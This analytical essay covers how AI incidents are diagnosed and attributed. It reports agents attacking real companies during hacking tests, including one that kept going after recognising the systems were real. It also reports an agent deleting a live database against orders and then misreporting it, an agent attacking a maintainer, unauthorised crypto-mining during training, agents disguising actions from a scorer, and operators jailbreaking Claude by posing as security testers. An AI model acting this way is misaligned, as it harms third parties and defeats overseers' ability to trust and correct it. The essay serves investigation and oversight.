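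In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. That seems right for the research model, which stopped once it had the facts. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because a false belief can explain why it began the attack but not why it continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 falls in between. It held a false belief, but it had reasoned its way into that belief against good evidence, and the belief allowed it to finish the task.

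A developer also has an interest in blaming the test setup rather than its product, although Anthropic published the details that count against its own conclusion. It later published what it called an alignment assessment of all four incidents, which contradicts the July explanation, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August, but there is no sign that a review of its records uncovered it. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the case after the news site The Information revealed it. Meta said that Irregular, a contractor that ran the test, had misconfigured it and given the model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape",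 according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A misconfiguration explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked a company it found there. To explain that, investigators would need to know what the model had been told and how it reasoned, and Meta had published neither when it confirmed the case.

Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. The cases from Anthropic, Meta and Google are evidence that models from several developers will attack real systems when a hacking test lets them reach those systems. They are weaker evidence that AI models can escape from secure tests, because all three developers used the same contractor and their cases are therefore not independent.

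### Suspecting AI too readily

After a summer like that, an investigator might start to see misaligned AI everywhere. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had already warned against this in their 2025 paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*. The paper criticises research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported that apes had learned to sign remarkably well, but closer study did not support many of the claims. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for example, concluded from video recordings that his chimpanzee Nim had mostly been responding to prompts from his teachers.

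Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often omit a control condition, don't say clearly what theory they are testing, and describe a model's output in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume the conclusion. If an experimenter tells a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it does, the result may show only that the model follows instructions. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that an AI system could scheme, but they call for better evidence.

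The Hugging Face evidence meets some of these demands. It comes from about 1,300 transcripts, so it is more than an anecdote, and OpenAI's later runs with different instructions are a rough control. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But other parts of the criticism still apply. Wijk and colleagues describe agents as "excited" and "altruistic", and they relied on an AI model to read most of the transcripts. They found that this model, which was also one of the two involved in the attack, often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

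A different mistake is to blame AI for something it had no part in. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The outages drew suspicion towards AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure.

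Clusters like this occur by chance more often than people expect. If major outages happened at random, averaging two a week, about three weeks a year would have five or more. AI did have an indirect role in at least one of the November failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That outage fits none of the three categories, because no AI system misbehaved and nobody used one to do harm.

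### Replit, Matplotlib and ROME

In several well-known incidents, the public evidence isn't good enough to tell whether the cause was misalignment, misuse or malfunction. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then falsely said that nobody could restore the data, and it also made up records. It later wrote that it had "panicked".

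The agent may have been covering its tracks, but language models also state false things confidently without any intent to deceive, so the false claim about the data may be almost as likely under malfunction as under misalignment. The word "panicked" is even weaker evidence, because the agent produced it when the customer demanded an explanation, and a confession is a natural way to continue that conversation whatever happened earlier. AI Investigations calls such statements "artifacts, not testimony" and lists no published investigation of the case. Replit announced that it would separate customers' live databases from those its agent works on, which is a sensible change under any of the explanations.

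The next case involves a dispute over whether anyone misused the agent. In February 2026 an agent offered a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer's background and published a personal attack on him. Whoever ran the agent might have ordered the attack, given the agent a combative personality and left it alone, or done nothing to encourage the attack. AI Investigations says that nobody has reliably identified this person and that how autonomously the agent acted is still disputed.

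The attack alone can't show the cause, because an agent could write the same article in all three situations. A denial from the operator wouldn't help much either, since a guilty operator would also say the agent had acted alone. The messages the agent received between the rejection and the article would be far more informative. If they contain no request for an attack, investigators would still need to check whether the agent's standing instructions encouraged one.

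While a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training an agent called ROME, the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training computers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfiguration or an intruder. That was a sound first guess, since both are common and nobody had much experience with agents causing such alerts.

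But the alerts kept returning at irregular times. The team compared them with its training records and found that the alerts came while the agent was running commands. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though neither was part of any task it had been given.

Matching the times of the alerts to the agent's commands can be strong evidence. If the agent had been running commands half of the time, ten independent alerts would all have fallen within those periods by chance only about once in 1,000 cases. A coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the match doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. The team saw the behaviour as a side effect of training the agent to succeed at its tasks by using tools. That would make it misalignment, but the public account includes too little of the agent's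 reasoning for outsiders to check the team's explanation.

### Evidence that separates the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator should collect and divides the factors behind an incident into three types. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as a malicious instruction on a web page. Cognitive factors are errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. An incident can involve all three, so investigators don't have to assign it to one category at the start.

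To find out which factors were present, Ezell and colleagues recommend obtaining the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include the user's prompts and the agent's recorded reasoning, which public incident reports seldom contain. AI Investigations objects that the framework doesn't cover agents that appear to pursue their own goals, or describe how to weigh competing explanations. But investigators can use the same evidence to weigh explanations by asking how probable that evidence is under each cause.

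| Evidence | Suggests misuse | Suggests malfunction | Suggests misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent received | A person asked for the harm | Instructions were false, vague or contradictory | Instructions ruled the action out |
| Reasoning recorded before the act | Treats the harm as the assigned task | Contains a mistaken belief | Recognises the action as off limits and goes ahead |
| Reruns with one thing changed | Harm stops without the request | Harm stops when the mistake is corrected | Harm continues after the correction |
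| Training records | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | Similar behaviour earned rewards and became more common |

None of this evidence is conclusive. Recorded reasoning is better evidence than a later confession, because the agent produced it before anyone asked it to explain itself, but it may not show everything that influenced the agent. Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The cases they noticed were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but they could not rule out subtler disguises. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's transcript with logs the agent could not change, such as those of a firewall on another machine.

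The same agent can behave differently each time it is rerun, so although one repeat of the harm shows that it was not a freak event, investigators need a series of runs to learn how often it happens. Outsiders can seldom do these reruns. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts, but could not run the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They could therefore report what its agents wrote during the attack, but could not test whether the agents would have stopped if one circumstance had been different.

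Some evidence disappears within hours. Shutting an agent down can erase the working memory that contains its latest instructions and reasoning, but leaving it running may allow more damage. AI Investigations advises responders to cancel the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to end the process only as a last resort. It also advises them not to begin by asking the agent why it acted as it did, because the question and answer would become part of the record they need to examine.

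## Naming the laboratory or state behind an AI incident

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and gave them their task. In most other AI incidents, different people do these things, so someone who reads that "Chinese AI" attacked a hospital can't tell whether the developer, the operator or the person who set the task was Chinese.

Naming the laboratory or state behind an AI incident can merge four claims: which model acted, who built it, who operated it, and who ordered or paid for the attack. Each claim needs its own evidence, and different people hold the evidence for different claims.

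| Claim | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted | Request logs, access keys, settings files | The company running the model, or whoever finds the attacker's server |
| Who built it | Release records, comparison with published models | The public for well-known models, otherwise the developer |
| Who operated it | Accounts, payments, internet addresses, typed instructions | Model providers, hosting companies, victims |
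| Who sponsored the operator | Orders, salaries, private messages, informants | Intelligence services, police, the operators themselves |

A laboratory may be able to identify its own model quickly from its logs, but it has no comparable record of who employs the user.

### What a model's country reveals about its user

Artex, a hacking tool that spread in the second half of 2026, shows that the software, model and operator behind an attack can come from different countries. It is open-source software that turns a written goal into a series of attacks, using whichever language model the user connects to it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists American models such as Claude and GPT as options, as well as Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*,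 identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer who denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Both criminals and states use the tool. An attack could therefore involve Chinese software, an American model and an operator in Brazil.

Chinese models are the most common in attackers' copies of Artex. The FBI explains that DeepSeek's Flash models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no visible guardrails when the user describes the work as security testing. Those advantages appeal to a thief as much as to a Chinese spy. Suppose 80% of Chinese state operations with Artex use a Chinese model, compared with 60% of all other operations with Artex. A Chinese model would then be 1.33 times as likely in a Chinese state operation as in any other, so finding one would raise an investigator's estimate that the Chinese state was responsible from 30% to only 36%.

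Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own machines, and its developer gets no record of what they do with it. A company that hosts a model has records, but the account holder may not be the person responsible. A reseller can serve hundreds of customers through one account. According to SecurityBrief's summary of a Google report, attackers have also used proxy systems, compromised credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide where their activity came from. When credentials have been compromised, the account holder may be another victim.

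Traces of a model found after an attack may not come from the attacker. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the intrusion into its systems because the guardrails on other models had blocked the work. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, uses the case to argue against sorting models into good and bad by country. He is writing about trade and security policy, but investigators could make the same mistake by attributing traces of GLM to the intruder instead of to Hugging Face's own analysis.

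*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, December 2026) quoted an Atlantic Council fellow who said that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. That may well be true, but it is a prior and weak grounds for attributing these breaches to China. The FBI had already reported that a variety of attackers had been using Artex since August, so using it no longer marked anyone as an early adopter. The officials who linked the breaches to China may have had much better evidence, such as servers known from earlier operations.

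### Asking the model what it is

Investigators with access to a running agent can ask which model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often called itself ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that it did so in five of eight answers and gave its real name in the other three.

One likely reason for the mistake is that language models learn from web text, which by then contained many conversations in which a chatbot introduced itself as ChatGPT. Another possibility is distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Either process could produce the wrong name, so the mistake alone doesn't prove deliberate copying.

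Suppose ChatGPT identifies itself as ChatGPT 95% of the time. If V3 also does so 62.5% of the time, as in Beyer's test, the answer "ChatGPT" favors ChatGPT over V3 by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An investigator who had thought the two models equally likely should then be only 60% sure that the agent runs on ChatGPT. Because Beyer's test had only eight answers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4.

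An agent's answer about which model it is can be worthless, because its operator can instruct it to use another name. The provider's logs are much better evidence. If investigators can't get those, they can ask the agent and several known models the same unusual questions and compare the answers. Even a perfect match would identify only the model, not who was operating it.

### Anthropic's Chinese espionage case

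Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the misuse of an AI model to a state. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got Claude to take part by posing as employees of legitimate security companies running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

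Anthropic could tell from its logs that the model was Claude. It also knew which accounts the operators had used, and it banned them as it found them over the next ten days. Anthropic attributed the campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group" that it named GTG-1002, and its shorter accompanying announcement expressed "high confidence" in this. But the 13-page report sets out no evidence for the link to China. It gives no internet addresses, account details or language clues, and it describes no overlap with a known Chinese group.

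Some details suggest espionage. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams for longer operations, and it called the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated. But criminals also sell access to hacked networks, and states other than China also spy on technology companies and foreign governments.

The campaign's scale is also weaker evidence of state backing than it once was. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Anthropic warns that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to mount similar attacks. If an AI agent lets five people do the work of fifty, investigators can't infer from the amount of work that a government funded it.

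The security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. Other critics doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic described. Anthropic corrected one figure in its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction makes the attack look slower but doesn't affect the question of who ordered it.

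Beaumont's objection matters most for attribution, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. The company may have had good reasons to withhold its evidence, since publishing it would help the group change its habits and help others imitate it. Politicians and journalists who repeat Anthropic's conclusion don't confirm it. Some of the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations that Anthropic says it notified could have checked the conclusion against their own records, but Anthropic names none of them, so outsiders can't tell from the report whether any did.

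An outsider has to treat the attribution as testimony. Suppose a reader was already 50% sure that China was behind a campaign like this, and thinks Anthropic would name China 90% of the time if China was guilty and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The reader should then be 82% sure. But if Anthropic's analysts relied partly on China's reputation for spying, they would name China more often when someone else was guilty, so the 20% is too low. If the true figure is 50%, the reader should be only 64% sure.

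### Russian comments in the code

A year later Google was more cautious about a similar case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers a system that the researchers called exploit_agent. The system compares software before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed, then attacks computers whose owners haven't installed the update. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google believes this case was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish.

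Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers, based on Russian-language comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. The comments included an instruction to enter access keys in a settings file, not in a chat. The researchers found the system on an exposed server with data stolen from victims. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Matthews (2026) describes the users of such systems as criminals.

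Suppose an investigator had started with the priors below, and that 80% of Russian-speaking attackers leave comments in Russian.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of Russian comments | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state | 10% | 0.8 | 0.080 | 24% |
| Russian-speaking criminals | 30% | 0.8 | 0.240 | 72% |
| Anyone else | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 4% |

The comments more than double the probability that the Russian state was responsible, because they rule out most people who don't write Russian. But criminals are still three times as likely as the state, as they were before. The comments also don't show that the operators were in Russia, since millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany speak Russian.

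The operator may not have written the comments. The note about access keys contains instructions for a user, so whoever wrote it may have built the system for other people. Such comments are also easier to forge now, because someone who knows no Russian can have a language model write them fluently. The 0.02 in the table may therefore be too low.

Some news coverage claimed more than Google did. Stevenson (2026), in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, described Russian-speaking hackers as "Russian AI bots", under a picture that included President Putin. Readers could easily conclude that the model, its operators and their sponsor were all Russian. Google's evidence concerned only the language of the comments, and Otto reports that the system used both frontier models and locally hosted ones. The Lithuanian news site 15min described the code only as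 Russian-language in its headline, but its article *Prancūzija tapo dirbtinio intelekto pagrindu vykdomos programišių atakos taikiniu* carries the keyword "Russian sabotage".

### The right state but the wrong unit

Investigators can agree on the state behind an attack and still disagree about who within it was responsible. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, the WhisperGate operation struck Ukrainian government systems. The attackers posed as Polish hackers and left messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, recount how security companies came to agree that Russia's GRU was responsible but disagreed about which unit. ESET attributed the operation to Sandworm, an established GRU group, with "varying degrees of confidence". CrowdStrike noticed that it resembled Sandworm's earlier NotPetya program,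 while Microsoft tracked the attackers as a new group. In 2024 American prosecutors charged five members of a different unit, 29155, which was better known for assassinations and sabotage. Its hacking group is often called Ember Bear.

Adamov and Carlsson then gave the technical evidence to eight machine-learning programs. Five attributed it to Sandworm and three to Ember Bear. Since the programs were trained only on data from groups that Adamov and Carlsson class as Russian state-sponsored, the test could not show whether they would have identified Russia rather than another country.

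They also asked ChatGPT for the five most likely culprits. It gave Sandworm 80%, three other groups 70%, 65% and 60%, and North Korea's Lazarus Group 55%. These add up to 330%, although the question was about a single attack. Ember Bear wasn't on the list. One reason ChatGPT gave for choosing Sandworm was that others had already linked the group to WhisperGate. An analyst who treated ChatGPT's answer as a second opinion would be counting those earlier attributions twice.

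Adamov and Carlsson are optimistic that a properly tuned language model can solve such cases, because the evidence for Ember Bear looked stronger when they gave the model more threat intelligence. But they already knew the answer, and they tested only one attack. A better test would use cases the researchers had not yet solved.

### Who gains from the answer

Organizations that attribute AI incidents often have a stake in the result. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to create an attack on a piece of software. It didn't name the model, but it said it was "highly likely" that neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos was used, according to Lapshin on the investment site Oninvest. Google has the best evidence about Gemini because it can search Gemini's records, but it also has the strongest motive to clear it. It has no such records for Mythos. Outsiders would learn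 more if Google explained how it reached its conclusion about each model.

Google has more than one source of evidence about an attack. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Gemini, the group's own research and the work that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, does inside hacked companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. A laboratory with such limited evidence may be very sure of what the operators typed but know little about what they did elsewhere.

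A claim that hurts the person making it is usually more believable. Anthropic invited criticism of its safeguards by admitting that Claude did most of the work in an espionage campaign, although the admission also advertised what Claude could do. Blaming China was less awkward for Anthropic, which had stopped serving companies under Chinese control two months earlier and had long argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. A failure of safeguards also looks more forgivable if the adversary was a government rather than an amateur. These incentives are a reason to want the evidence for the attribution, though they don't suggest that Anthropic named the wrong culprit.

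Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released open models, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate such models out of existence.

Governments often have the best evidence about sponsors, because they can intercept messages and recruit informants. They also decide which findings to publish. If they publish more of what they find about rivals than about allies, their public record will be skewed in the same way as the security companies' reports, even if every accusation is true. Diplomacy can also have the opposite effect, because a government may keep quiet during trade talks about a rival it knows to be guilty.

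### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that the research organisation RAND began in spring 2025 to explore what American officials might do before they know who is responsible for an attack. In each two-hour run, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken control of vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world.

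Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top positions, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, but only one of the 12 people in the third group did.

In the first half, the organisers did not tell the players who was responsible. Every group discussed the most likely culprit, and the players' preferred responses depended heavily on who they thought it was. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against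 China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then, a group that had acted on a suspicion of China would have antagonised the country whose help it most needed.

The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Such neutral measures can be the best choice even when one suspect is much more likely than the others. Suppose China and a runaway AI are the only suspects. Mobilising against China does 10 units of harm if the AI did it, cooperating with China does 4 if China did it, and relying on neutral measures does 2 either way. For a committee that is 60% sure of China, the expected harm is 4 from mobilising, 2.4 from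 cooperating and 2 from neutral measures. Mobilising has the least expected harm only when the committee is more than 80% sure. If double counting had raised its confidence from 60% to 85%, it would mobilise even though the evidence didn't justify it.

Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected each culprit, so the exercise can't show that officials assume China is to blame. In the heading for their discussion of attribution, they ask whether China was involved and name no other suspect, which suggests that China was prominent in the players' minds. But they wrote the heading after the exercise, so it may reflect their own thinking rather than the players'. The exercise's designers also influenced which suspects the players considered. RAND's summary of the first half mentions both "implicated state actors" and the need to contain AI agents, and the exercise belongs to a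 series about advanced AI. Players in such a series would probably think of a runaway AI sooner than officials responding to a real attack would.

The results are also closer to four observations than to fifty, because the members of each group talked to one another. The organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND's wider programme includes 52 runs across nine scenarios, according to Girven, but runs about other crises add little to what is known about this one.

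Exercises like this are a good way to learn which facts a decision depends on and which options people overlook. To measure how expectations affect attribution, RAND would have to change one thing at a time. It could give half the groups a clue pointing to China and the other half an equally strong clue pointing to another country, then ask each player for a private estimate before the discussion. Smith and colleagues are considering future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. Those runs would be most informative if the first answer players received was sometimes wrong.

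## Which remedies work

Intelligence agencies have known for decades that an early suspicion can distort the rest of an investigation. Their best-known remedy is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required structured techniques of this kind in intelligence work. Few people had tested ACH by then, and the results since have mostly been disappointing. Some lesser-known remedies have better evidence.

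### ACH on a small case

Suppose a company's customer database disappears overnight. An analyst using ACH first lists the possible explanations (step 1): hackers, an employee with a grudge and a faulty maintenance script. The analyst then lists the evidence (step 2) and rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent (step 3).

| Evidence | Hackers | Employee | Faulty script |
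|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion ran under an administrator's account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The server log shows a foreign login to that account an hour earlier | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| The firewall flagged the foreign login | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| A security contractor reported the foreign login | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Nobody copied the data or demanded money | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| The backups are untouched | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first row fits every explanation equally well, so the analyst removes it (step 4). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings (step 5), because Heuer wanted people to try to disprove explanations instead of collecting support for them. Hackers score −2, the script −3 and the employee −4, so hackers look most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether this result depends on a few doubtful pieces of evidence (step 6), reports how likely each explanation is (step 7) and lists future findings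 that would change the conclusion (step 8).

Three of the rows describe the same login. If the analyst merges them, hackers and the employee score −2 each and the script scores −1, so the script becomes the most likely explanation. A careful analyst might notice the duplication at step 6, but the scoring doesn't prevent it.

ACH also doesn't account for base rates. The totals would be the same whether scripts had caused 80% of similar deletions in the past or 8%. The analyst could add a row for "most deletions are accidents", but it would count against the hacker hypothesis by two points at most, however rare hackers were.

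An analyst could instead apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence by estimating how probable each clue is under each explanation, counting the login once, and treating the three remaining clues as independent.

| | Hackers | Employee | Faulty script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Foreign login | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| No theft or ransom demand | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Backups untouched | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
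| Posterior | 4% | 8% | 88% |

The script is now clearly the most likely explanation. But Bayes' rule doesn't protect against counting the same evidence more than once either. If the analyst counted the login three times here, the probability of hackers would rise from 4% to 84%.

### What happened when people tested it

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004; republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company to analyse the 1989 gun-turret explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy first accused one of the dead sailors, Clayton Hartwig, of causing the explosion on purpose, and later apologised to his family. Participants weighed that theory against a loading error and a friction spark, using 60 pieces of evidence that arrived in four rounds. Half of them used ACH.

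Participants almost never misjudged which explanation a clue favoured, but they gave more weight to clues that favoured the explanation they already preferred. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their rating of the next round's evidence for it was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 12 people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the 12 who had, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

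The result for novices is encouraging, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The statistical test also treated nine readings from each person as independent observations, much as the analyst above treated three reports of one login as three clues.

In the most informative test, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use ACH after a half-day of training or to use any method they liked. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5% to 45%) and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

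| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made analysts much less likely to use the base rates, without making them better at choosing the right tribe. Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule of counting negative ratings alone. Most used a better method, adding up the evidence on both sides.

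After the task, the same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Individual estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, though this difference could be due to chance. The analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which traits were informative, but they didn't turn that knowledge into more accurate probabilities.

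Martha Whitesmith's 2016 experiment tested the form of ACH that the British government was teaching its analysts, using a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons, according to ScienceGate's *serial position effects*. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. But the experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Whitesmith also combined the results of earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis, which makes tests on people who aren't analysts more relevant.

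Maegherman, Ask and colleagues studied a larger sample of 191 law students in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. The students read about a crime with a main suspect and could ask six of 24 questions about it. Those taught ACH did no better than those given general information about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so ACH had little bias to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

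### What can be said for ACH

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method (ACH) "surprisingly effective" and recommends it to analysts who want to leave a record of how they reached their judgement. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal methods in 2000 and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). But Cheikes and colleagues point out that ACH helped Folker's analysts with only one of his two problems.

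Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the tribe experiment didn't test it on the work it suits best. Participants were given all four explanations, so they couldn't forget one, and the 12 tidy statistics were fairly easy to remember. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one, but that doesn't follow, because a written matrix is most useful when there is too much evidence to remember. However, nobody has shown that ACH helps in such cases, and the Iowa experiment, which used 60 pieces of evidence, found no benefit for experienced analysts.

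Another possible reply is that Heuer's influence may have reduced confirmation bias among analysts before anyone tested them, as a reader suggested in a note on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents. The tribe experiment offers some support, since 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew up a matrix with ACH's layout without being told to. If so, the habit of comparing explanations may be useful even though the scoring rule isn't.

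ACH's strongest advantage is its written record. Nine analysts reached conclusions that contradicted their own matrices, but a reviewer could at least have seen this. Heuer's other advice, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, was to state assumptions openly and test how much the conclusion depends on them. Analysts who used ACH did this far more often. An agency could therefore reasonably keep the matrix and that check, drop the scoring rule and add a row for the priors.

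Companies continue to adopt ACH without testing its accuracy. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, combines it with fixed grades for common types of evidence (Hilt, in *Threat Attribution Framework*). For example, a single internet address always gets a low grade and custom-built malware a high one. Analysts can't raise a grade because the evidence fits their suspect, which should reduce double counting. But a fixed grade isn't a likelihood ratio, which would also depend on how likely other groups are to leave the same evidence. Custom malware is strong evidence against its owner only if nobody else is using it, and the Russian group Turla has used Iranian tools.

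TrendAI also gives each new cluster of activity a temporary name, such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, until a review board agrees on a permanent one. This seems sensible because naming a suspect early made O'Brien's participants more inclined to confirm his guilt. Hilt doesn't report how often the resulting attributions are right.

### Examining the evidence before the suspect

Analysts using ACH have to resist their own expectations, while sequential unmasking is meant to keep expectations from influencing examiners in the first place. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA evidence in 2008. A sample containing several people's DNA often has faint signals that may or may not be real. An examiner who has seen the suspect's profile can easily accept the faint signals that match it and dismiss the rest. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner decides which signals are real before seeing the suspect's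 profile.

The best evidence for this order comes from fingerprint examination. In a 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked features on a crime-scene print before and after seeing the print they were comparing it with. In about 90% of the matches they declared, examiners had added or removed features after seeing the second print. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison.

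Not all such changes are mistakes. Examiners who did not declare a match were more likely to add features when both prints came from the same finger, so the second print sometimes helped them see real features. It is better to let examiners revise their reading and require them to record each change than to ban changes, which would discard good information. A reviewer can then discount features that were marked only after the examiner saw the suspect's print. The FBI introduced separate documentation of the crime-scene print after the Mayfield case.

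DNA evidence from a real rape case also shows how much context can matter. The original laboratory, which knew about the case, concluded that it could not exclude a suspect as a source of the DNA. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian later gave the same data to 17 examiners who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. This is a single case, and laboratories differ in how they read mixed samples, so context may not explain the whole difference. Studies like these show that the order of information matters, but there is much less direct evidence of how many errors sequential unmasking prevents in everyday work.

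Sometimes an examiner can't interpret a trace without context. An analyst looking at a firewall alert needs to know what traffic is normal on that network and whether an authorised security test is under way. An analyst who didn't know about the test would have mistaken the Michigan Democrats' own testers for Russian hackers. But the analyst doesn't need to know that the chief executive suspects Russia. A case manager who knows everything can pass on the test schedule without mentioning the suspicion.

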